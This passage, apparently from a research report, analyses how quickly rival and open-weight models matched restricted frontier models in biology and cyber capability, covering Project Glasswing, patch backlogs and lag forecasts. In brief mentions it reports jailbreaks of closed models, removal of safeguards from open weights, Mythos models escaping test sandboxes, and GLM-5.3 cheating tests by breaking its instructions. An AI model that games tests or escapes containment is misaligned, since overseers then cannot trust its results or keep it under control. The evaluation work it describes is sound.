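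Anthropic did not predict how long these protections would be useful, but its safety policy covered the case in which another developer reached the same capability without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that this would add little to the total risk.

On 29 May 2025, a week after the release of Opus 4, Lawfare published *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?* by Steven Adler, who had led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI. Adler (2025) treated Opus 4 as an early sign of similar models without restrictions. Adler wrote that once one leading developer has built a system, a handful of others can often do the same "within months", which is an explicit but loose forecast of the **rival lag**. Adler also forecast the **open-weight lag**, but without a duration, writing that widely accessible models with the same abilities would follow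 "soon" and that some would be downloadable.

Adler based this partly on the few months between o1 and R1, and on how often the leading models changed places on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from different models. Adler did not think Anthropic had any secret technique, so others could reach the same level with enough data and chips. No law required them to take the same precautions. Anthropic's testers had found that R1 had few guardrails against sensitive biological requests, although it was not yet very capable in biology.

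Adler notes that the o1 comparison is imprecise because companies keep models private for varying periods before announcing them, and that another company might already have had a model that matched Opus 4. Adler also accepts that Anthropic might have overestimated the danger, because few people want to make such weapons and the materials could be harder to obtain than expected.

The first part of the forecast was right. On 17 July 2025, eight weeks after Anthropic released Opus 4, OpenAI classified its new ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology. OpenAI did this as a precaution, and it didn't prove that the two systems were equally capable, but Anthropic had made much the same judgment about Opus 4. OpenAI also added safeguards, so the public still had no unrestricted equivalent.

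The end of the open-weight lag is harder to date. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it gave a copy extra training in biology to test how capable an attacker could make the model. OpenAI concluded that even this copy remained below its High threshold. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from November 2025, was still worse than Opus 4 at long computer-security and software tasks.

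The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025, well after Opus 4. The open-weight lag for Opus 4 was therefore probably between about 6 and 13 months. Neither limit comes from a biology test, so the lag in biology could be different.

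The Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about laboratory problems, provides some evidence on biology. In the original study, from spring 2025, the best model scored 43.8% and virologists answering in their own fields scored 22.1%, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives GLM-5.2 a score of 56.4% on the questions without images, where experts scored 21.1%. The two sets of questions differ, but by the time GLM-5.2 came out, open-weight models had probably passed the best closed models of spring 2025 on this kind of question. On this evidence, Adler's "soon" was about right, although the word is vague enough to fit many outcomes.

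### What GLM-5.2 agreed to do

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, citing TechCrunch, reports that the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the newer closed models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it.

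Other evaluators found that GLM-5.2 did refuse some requests. The findings probably differ mostly because the evaluators made different requests. The last row of the table uses a test described in *BioTIER* (2026), which checks whether a model declines high-risk biological requests and still answers harmless ones.

| Evaluator | What it asked for | GLM-5.2's refusals |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | Offensive cyber tasks and biology tasks with both harmful and legitimate uses | None |
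| CAISI | 30 cyber requests with an openly malicious purpose | Most |
| CAISI | 10 tasks developing working attacks on software flaws | None |
| CAISI | Sensitive biology questions | Fewer than US models, more than other Chinese models |
| Reflection AI | 398 high-risk biology requests | 35.9% or less |

GLM-5.2 mostly refused when the user stated a malicious purpose and complied when the same kind of work looked like an ordinary technical task, so a person planning harm would leave the purpose out. CAISI did not try removing the refusals from the downloaded weights, so its results show how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts alone.

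Closed models can also be jailbroken. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in models from xAI and Google, though those companies can still fix the models they host.

The estimates of GLM-5.2's lag are fairly consistent. CAISI put it six months behind overall and, on cyber alone, level with a model released four months earlier. Of these estimates, only SaferAI's "few months" covers biology directly. CAISI's biology test cannot confirm that estimate, because it scores whether a model complies and how much detail it gives, not whether its answers are correct.

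### Test scores and real danger

Most biology tests for AI models are written exams. In several of those Reflection AI used, the model is given four to ten statements and must select every correct one and no others. Open-weight models now do well on this demanding test of knowledge. On a set of questions about laboratory work with dangerous pathogens, all 13 models scored between 48.3% and 61%, while a score of 31% would beat the median expert. The top five were within one percentage point of each other.

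Scores on one test are a poor guide to scores on another. Beam, Reflection AI's own model, came first on that examination but eleventh on both tests in which models had to carry out a multi-step task on a computer.

Examinations also leave out the person using the model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. The 153 participants, who had little experience, were given eight weeks to complete a series of tasks. Half could use only the internet. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, with the safety classifiers switched off.

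Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), and the difference was not significant. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without it.

This is the most direct evidence on the worry that led Anthropic to restrict Opus 4, and it suggests that the model's help to beginners was modest. But so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it does not settle the matter. People with AI also got further through most of the steps. Across all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They warn against treating the result as a worst case, since models and users are both improving.

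The trial also suggests why exam scores overstate practical help. Beginners may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and the models often made mistakes on one of the harder tasks. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. Someone with training could probably get more out of the same model, so two models with equal scores could pose very different risks depending on who has access to them.

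AI helps beginners much more with work on a computer than with laboratory work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a 2026 study in which beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on digital biology tasks as those with only the internet. Matching test scores are therefore better evidence that two models are equally dangerous for the digital parts of a project than for the laboratory parts.

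Reflection AI ran a much smaller trial before releasing Beam in November 2026. Twenty people without a scientific education, ten using Beam and ten using the open-weight Kimi K3, had five hours to write a laboratory plan. Nine of the Beam group and eight of the Kimi group scored zero. The Kimi group's average was higher, 6.6 against 0.4, but one person accounted for about 85% of its points.

Reflection AI concluded that neither model offers material help to novices, which is more than the trial can support. The trial had no group without AI, so it could not measure how much either model helped. It was also too small to rule out rare successes. Even if all ten people in a group fail, the true success rate could be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. The averages also understate the importance of the one high score, because the main worry with such weapons is the rare person who succeeds.

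### How long the restrictions keep their value

Restrictions on a closed model may also slow its imitators. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 matches leading Western models on general tests but is well behind on cyber attacks, possibly because its developer, Moonshot, trained it partly on Claude's answers, as a US official alleged. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced cyber requests, so those answers would contain little about attacks. If so, the classifiers lengthened the open-weight lag in cyber attacks, the capability they were meant to restrict. The same could be true of biology, but the published scores do not show it.

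Anthropic has kept its safeguards even though open-weight models have probably caught up with Opus 4. According to *BioTIER*, it applied protections equivalent to ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026. These safeguards still make sense if the newest closed models are more capable than any open-weight model. But they restrict access only to that extra capability, and at the current pace open-weight models match it within months.

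Developers of open-weight models can use the same comparison to justify a release. Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", partly because similar models were already available. This is reasonable for a single release, since people would still have had GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 if Beam had been withheld. But every published model raises the baseline for the next comparison, so open-weight models could become dangerous through a series of small improvements, none of which looks material on its own.

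## Claude Mythos Preview, 2026: time for defenders to patch software

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organisations. It judged that the model could beat all but the most skilled people at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic wanted software makers to patch their flaws before attackers had a similar model. Several people, including three at Anthropic, predicted how many months software makers would have to do this, so this case has more explicit lag forecasts than any earlier one.

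Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's developers, in a few weeks. It found some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model at the time, had found about 500 zero-days in open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

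Anthropic attributed these skills to general progress in coding and reasoning. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* pointed out that every other leading developer was pursuing the same improvements, which suggested a short **rival lag**.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called its access programme Project Glasswing. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, used the model to search their own products for flaws. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access and could scan open-source code, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It promised a public report within 90 days and published one after 45.

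A general release depended on a separate task, building safeguards that would detect and block the most dangerous outputs. Anthropic planned to try these safeguards on a less capable Opus model, but it set no date for the general release. Its May report, *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), said that no company, including Anthropic, yet had strong enough safeguards.

Caution may not have been the only reason for the restriction. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Axios that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* notes that some critics dismissed the restriction as publicity, and that the model could cost five times as much to use as an Opus model. A developer gives up less revenue by withholding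 a model that few customers could afford.

Anthropic acknowledged on the first day that the plan also had a timing problem, because defending the world's computer systems might take years while AI would advance substantially within months. Glasswing could therefore succeed only if the partners fixed the most dangerous flaws first.

In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic said it would extend access to Mythos Preview, which about 50 organisations then had, to about 150 more in over 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare, once each had met its security requirements. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

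### What people predicted

Anthropic's announcement contained only an implied forecast, that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". Its staff gave numbers in interviews. The widely repeated range of six to 18 months is Axios' paraphrase of Graham. Semafor's *Anthropic co-founder* (2026) reported a forecast that Jack Clark gave at a conference a week later. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had defended the staged release of GPT-2 while at OpenAI. *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported two forecasts that Dario Amodei gave at an event on 5 May.

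The best-known outside forecast came from Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, who spoke to Platformer on the day of the announcement.

| Date in 2026 | Forecaster | Event | Stated time | Implied dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Stamos | Open-weight models catch up in bug finding | "something like six months" | About 7 October 2026 |
| 7 April | Graham | Other companies release models with similar powers | Six to 18 months | 7 October 2026 to 7 October 2027 |
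| 13 April | Clark | Other companies have equally capable models | Soon | None |
| 13 April | Clark | Chinese open-weight models have these capabilities | Within a year and a half | By 13 October 2027 |
| 5 May | Amodei | Other AI labs catch up | About one to three months | 5 June to 5 August 2026 |
| 5 May | Amodei | Chinese models catch up | "maybe six to 12 months" | 5 November 2026 to 5 May 2027 |
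| 2 June | Anthropic | "Many other AI companies" have Mythos-class models | 6 to 12 months | 2 December 2026 to 2 June 2027 |

These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because they are about different events. Graham predicted when other companies would release a similar model, which is close to the **access lag**. Anthropic's June forecast was about the **rival lag**, but for "many" companies instead of the first one. Stamos predicted the **open-weight lag**, and only for finding flaws. His standard was "the foundation models", meaning the leading closed models in general, rather than Mythos Preview specifically.

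The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, repeated a report that OpenAI was about six months behind. In June David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, said the United States led China by only six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Sacks was speaking about AI generally, so his estimate is a weak guide to the gap in hacking skills.

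Amodei then treated the Chinese lag as a deadline. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Firms Have 6 Months to Patch Software Vulnerabilities* quotes him as saying that defenders had "roughly that amount of time to fix all these vulnerabilities". This assumes that Chinese developers keep pace with the leader, and that the American companies he expected to catch up within three months would keep their own models under control.

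### How close GPT-5.5 came

An unnamed source told Axios that OpenAI was already finishing a similar model on the day of Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 before the end of April.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested both companies' models on simulated computer networks. The first simulation is an attack on a company network in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The other represents an industrial control system. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, an early version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the company network. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6. AISI later reported results for GPT-5.5 and for a newer version of Mythos Preview, the one that Glasswing partners used, in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

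| Model | Company network completed | Industrial system completed |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 attempts | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | None |
| Mythos Preview, partners' version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

GPT-5.5 therefore matched the early version but did worse than the one Anthropic was withholding. Ten attempts are too few to measure the gap well. If GPT-5.5 and the partners' version were equally good, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 37% of the time on the company network and about 21% on the industrial system. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the models started with a foothold inside them, so the results do not show that either model could break into a well-defended company.

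Broader evidence supports a real gap in writing exploits. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cyber tests into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% range: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). A rival at GPT-5.5's level that improved at the usual pace would have needed about four more months to match Mythos Preview, though the wide ranges make that figure rough.

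Epoch AI also explains why many people thought the two models were equal. Some of the first comparisons used the early version of Mythos Preview. Others used tests on which both models were near the maximum score, so a large difference in ability would barely show.

The gap in finding flaws was smaller. The Decoder reports that the security company XBOW tested how often each model found known flaws. Mythos Preview found roughly 92% (about 11 for every one it missed) and GPT-5.5 roughly 88% (about 7.5 for every one it missed). XBOW added that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money. An attacker willing to wait could therefore make up much of the difference with GPT-5.5.

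The **rival lag** was therefore under a month for finding flaws and probably several months for writing exploits. The **access lag** for finding flaws was also under a month, because OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 to the public. The company restricted access more tightly for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a separate version for security work.

### Mythos 5 and the open-weight models

Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5, on 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. It was modestly better, succeeding 36.7% of the time on a set of simulated intrusions by the security company Irregular, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8. The US government then suspended access to Mythos 5 and to another new Anthropic model, Fable 5.

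From 6 October, one day short of six months after the original announcement, security professionals could apply to one of three access tiers, which included Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November and said it was better at finding flaws and less prone to escape from closed test environments. These dates fall within Anthropic's own release window and do not mark the end of any diffusion lag.

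Open-weight models improved quickly on general tasks but more slowly at hacking. Axios reported that GLM-5.2 impressed users in June by matching Opus 4.8 at long autonomous tasks. But CAISI estimated a four-month lag in cyber ability, which puts GLM-5.2 level with a model from about February, before Mythos Preview's jump in ability.

Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes it as approaching American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost. But Kimi K3 was well behind Western models on cyber attacks, so the **open-weight lag** for writing exploits was more than three months. Later models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and newer members of the Kimi K3 family, may have come closer, but as with Kimi K3, strong general scores would not establish that.

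The open-weight lag may be much shorter for finding flaws. Epoch AI cites a claim by AISLE, a start-up, that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is easier than finding it in a large program, so this does not show that the small models are equivalent to Mythos Preview.

### Right, wrong or unresolved

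| Forecast | Status on 5 December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stamos: open-weight models in about six months | Unresolved | Strong signs of progress, but no decisive test of bug finding |
| Graham: similar releases in six to 18 months | Wrong for finding flaws, unresolved for writing exploits | GPT-5.5 arrived in under a month but was weaker at exploits |
| Clark: equal models from other companies soon | Right | GPT-5.5 came close within weeks, though "soon" is a loose standard |
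| Clark: Chinese open-weight models within 18 months | Unresolved | Ten months remain |
| Amodei: other labs in one to three months | Roughly right | GPT-5.5 was level or nearly so at finding flaws and about four months behind on exploits |
| Amodei: Chinese models in six to 12 months | Unresolved | The range runs to May 2027 |
| Anthropic: many companies in 6 to 12 months | Unresolved | The range opened on 2 December |

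Stamos's forecast was wrong if he meant that open-weight models would catch up with the best closed models of October, because Anthropic had kept improving its own. If he meant the closed models of April, it is unclear whether he was right, because by June every public test Epoch AI knew of for finding flaws in source code had become too easy to separate the best models.

Graham's range was too long for the ability that was easier to match, and so was the six months that OpenAI was reported to be behind. Amodei's estimate was more accurate, but GPT-5.5 was already out when he gave it, so anyone could compare that model with Mythos Preview.

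Anthropic's June forecast will be hard to score even in 2027, because Anthropic did not say how many companies count as "many", though OpenAI alone is clearly not enough. The forecast was also about having such a model, and a company can keep a finished model private, as DeepMind did with Gopher.

### Finding flaws was easier than fixing them

By 22 May Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier.

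Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed. Public records suggest that software companies were at least dealing with far more flaws than usual. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) counts about 1,500 serious flaws that 21 notable organisations disclosed in June, over 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. Companies commonly disclose a flaw when they have a patch for it. Some of the increase may have come from Anthropic's credits and a similar OpenAI programme, which paid for much more searching than usual. Older models might have found many of the same flaws.

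The record is clearer for open-source software, because Anthropic publishes running totals. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) preserves the totals for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November. Both sets of totals include flaws of every severity and findings from Claude models other than Mythos Preview.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
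| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. Some reports are mistaken and some patches go unannounced, so the real backlog is smaller. But it would have to be several times smaller for maintainers to clear it in the six to 12 months that Amodei gave defenders.

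The delay began before maintainers received any reports. By November, Claude models had found 37,966 possible flaws. The six security firms that Anthropic pays to check such findings had reviewed 6,376 of them, or about one in six, and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic had reported fewer than a third of the confirmed flaws to maintainers. It had sent them another 3,225 findings without the outside check.

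Maintainers then had to understand each report, write a patch and test it. Many were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that average leaves out flaws that were still unpatched. Of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported by 22 May, maintainers had patched 75.

Companies that could repair their own code patched flaws much faster. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic tool, used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Opus 4.7 was publicly available and weaker than Mythos Preview, so the difference in speed came mostly from who did the repairs. A company can assign staff to fix its own code, while an open-source project often has to wait for a volunteer.

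This bottleneck was foreseeable. A week after the announcement, Shane Fry, a security executive, told Fortune (2026) that people were finding flaws faster than they were patching them. On 2 June Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them.

### Disputes over the numbers

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck compared the totals on Anthropic's dashboard with Anthropic's ledger of individual findings. In September, the ledger listed 202 fixes and the dashboard 421. In November, the ledger listed 217 and the dashboard 629. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported the lower number, from the ledger, which is probably too low because Anthropic had updated the ledger only in occasional batches. Even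 629 is less than 2% of the possible flaws that Claude models had found.

Garrity also found that Claude overrated the severity of flaws. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers graded, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. If the partners' count of 10,000 serious flaws were inflated to the same degree, about 5,600 would remain. That is still a large number, and the partners may have graded theirs more carefully.

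By November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) had traced 442 entries in the main public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total. Attackers were known to have exploited two of these flaws. The 442 probably exclude many flaws that partners found in their own products, because a company that finds a flaw with Claude doesn't have to credit Anthropic.

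The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, were among the least impressed by Mythos Preview. Only one of its first five findings in curl's code was a real security flaw, and its severity was low. Several AI scanners had already checked the code, which made it an unusually hard test, but the result suggests that older tools could find much of what Mythos Preview found.

The security writer Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust data it would not release. He calls this secrecy "a big problem" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026). Anthropic had a good reason to hide the details of unpatched flaws, since publishing them would help attackers. Publishing the total number of fixes by its partners would not have carried that risk, and the total would have been the best single measure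 of whether the restriction was working.

### Did the restriction still matter?

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued in June that ordinary criminal hacking no longer requires a leading model. An attacker with little skill had recently broken into several companies with the help of closed models from late 2025, and Uren thought the same attacker could now use a model running on a home computer. Anyone can easily remove the safeguards from such a model. Safeguards on closed models are also unreliable, because a criminal's request can look identical to a security tester's. Uren concluded that governments should spend their effort on better security and prepare for everyone to have a model as good as Mythos 5.

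Uren is persuasive about ordinary hacking, where the weak point is usually a poorly protected system. But withholding Mythos Preview was meant to restrict a rarer ability, finding and exploiting unnoticed flaws in well-tested software, and for that ability the debate was not yet moot in June. Uren's main example, the open-weight Kimi 2.5, was worse at finding and exploiting flaws than closed models released one or two months earlier, and those models were well below Mythos Preview. Uren also accepts that attackers could not simply ask an open-weight model to run a whole campaign.

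Other sceptics pointed to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released without causing a disaster. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because GPT-5.5 was worse at writing exploits and OpenAI could watch how people used it. It had also been out for only a few weeks, which is a short time to notice new attacks, particularly if the attackers are careful. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's abilities were more than hype and that wide availability would force defenders to patch much faster.

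Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) raises a different objection, that restricted releases concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies and may draw money away from repairing weak computer systems. Glasswing's membership partly supports this, because the first partners were mostly large technology companies, which already had good security teams, and Anthropic did not announce the expansion to power, water and healthcare organisations until eight weeks later. Anthropic did pay for some work on widely used open-source software, but repairs were slowest there.

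Mozilla is the best example of the restriction working as Anthropic intended. It owned the code, had people ready to repair it and fixed 271 flaws before any open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview. An open-source project with two volunteers got a list of flaws it could not keep up with. A longer release window would have helped that project only if it came with more people to write patches.

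## How the lag is measured today

The forecasts of when open-weight models would match Mythos Preview are mostly unresolved, so a developer planning another release window needs a different guide. The obvious one is the recent **open-weight lag**, the time open-weight models have taken to match closed ones. Researchers have published several estimates since October 2025, most of them between three and seven months. However, these usually measure from when the public can first use a closed model, which for a withheld model may be long after the announcement.

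### Matching scores and counting days

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses a simple version of the standard method:

1. Give open and closed models the same tests and combine each model's results into one score.
2. Note the day on which an open-weight model's weights became public.
3. Find the first day on which the public could use a closed model with at least that score.
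4. Count the days between the two dates.

The scores come from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models. The tests in the company's better-known Intelligence Index change between versions, which makes that index less suitable for comparisons over several years.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December nobody had published a better open-weight model, so the best open-weight score was 93 days behind. Raschka's estimate of about three months is the 93-day figure, which grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears and so depends partly on the date of measurement. The 64-day figure is closer to what a release window depends on, because it measures the time from the first closed model at that level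 to the first open-weight one.

American open-weight models were further behind. The best of them, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December.

### How close counts as a match

Test scores depend partly on luck, so researchers have to decide how close two scores must be to count as a match. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, its Capabilities Index. For an estimate published in May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been clearly better. It repeatedly drew random samples from its test results and recalculated the scores. If the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples, Epoch AI counted it as having plausibly caught up.

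Epoch AI found an average lag of four months under a lenient matching rule, and six months when it required the open-weight model to score higher outright. The lenient rule suits someone worried about misuse, since an attacker does not need proof that two models are equal. But it also counts some open-weight models as matches when they are probably a little worse.

In an earlier estimate, from October 2025, Epoch AI found an average lag of 3.5 months since January 2023, which it reported as three, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. For a time in 2024 the lag was zero, because Llama 3.1 scored level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model. The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the lag is growing, because the new figure is well inside the old interval and the two calculations used different rules.

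The choice of tests affects the measured lag as much as the rule does. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, compared models on four tests from the models' own period and scaled the scores so that the best result of that period was 100. By this method, Llama 3.1 was the first open-weight model to pass GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Depending on the tests used, Llama 3.1 had either caught up with the best closed model in the world or only just overtaken an outdated one.

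### The lag for one particular model

The standard method takes an open-weight model and measures how much earlier a closed model reached the same level. A developer withholding a model instead needs to know how long it will take for an open-weight model to match it. These two lags differ because closed models improve in jumps.

By Raschka's count, Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind closed models when it came out. But open-weight models took about 14 months to match the first GPT-4, even by Epoch AI's lenient rule. Closed models improved little on GPT-4 for most of that time, then moved ahead shortly before Llama 3.1 appeared. A company that withheld GPT-4 in March 2023 would therefore have had more than a year, rather than 71 days, before the public could download an equivalent.

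The difference has narrowed but not disappeared. On Epoch AI's index, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, above the eight-month-old GPT-5 (150.0) and below the five-month-old Gemini 3 Pro (153.5). Measuring back from Kimi K2.6 to Gemini 3 Pro gives a lag of five months, but the wait from GPT-5 to Kimi K2.6 was eight months. A developer who uses a published estimate to forecast the lag for its own model will therefore tend to expect an open-weight equivalent too soon.

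### Longer lags in cybersecurity

The lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of its work on the subject, reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. The estimated lags for hacking skills are also longer than most of the general estimates.

| Published | Source | Skills tested | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|---|
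| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | 3 months, average since 2023 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months, average for January to May |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber | 4 to 7 months when the weights came out |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber | 6 to 7 months, counted in October |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General | 3 months in December, 2 when the weights came out |

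AISI's July study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, is the most useful for release windows, because hacking was the reason for withholding Mythos Preview. One of its two parts consists of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, breaking weak encryption or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI classes 18 as suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task.

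The other part uses simulated networks, including a company network with a 32-step attack that AISI also used to test Mythos Preview. Each model attacked that network ten times.

| Open-weight model | Level on the short tasks | Level on the company network |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

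GLM-5.2 was four months behind at all four levels of difficulty, though eight expert tasks are too few to support a firm conclusion at that level. On the company network, it matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of what it is doing in a long task.

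DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the network than Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best closed models for hacking even when it was new. AISI's range of four to seven months therefore describes only the best open-weight model. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still well below the best closed American models.

In AISI's earlier internal tests, open-weight models released between January and September 2025 lagged closed models by 6 to 10 months. The lag then narrowed, even though closed models improved quickly up to February 2026. But AISI warns that this narrowing does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the larger jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. In the study, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched only closed models released before those jumps.

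Barry reports a more recent cyber estimate by Epoch AI, from October, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch AI's index of hacking tests, against 157 for GPT-5.4 in March and 162 for GPT-5.5 in April. The estimated lag is longer than the one AISI found, mostly because of the date to which it is counted. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, about four months after closed models had passed its score, and by mid-October the gap was six months. Epoch AI adds that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

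### Errors that shorten or lengthen the estimate

Several known errors make the measured lag too short. Epoch AI and Raschka both point out that leading developers do not always release their best models, so a closed model's release can come months after its developer had the capability. Raschka leaves out withheld models, so Mythos Preview does not count towards the closed record.

Developers of open-weight models may also tune them more heavily for well-known public tests. Epoch AI says open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, which fits the lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests noted earlier for R1. In October 2026 Epoch AI also gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, such as building data tools and drafting short reports. The closed models did best on well-defined tasks like coding, while the open-weight models struggled even with those.

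Sometimes a correct answer does not reflect the skill being tested. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on tests by the security company Irregular in which GLM-5.3 broke its instructions. A model that cheats can match the score of one that doesn't without having the same ability, although an attacker may not care how the model gets its answers.

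Weak elicitation of open-weight models makes the lag look longer than it is. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to do its best, for example with better instructions, extra tools or more training. AISI did little of this for the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. A skilled attacker who has the weights can spend months adapting a model to one purpose, so the lag for that attacker may be shorter than the measured one.

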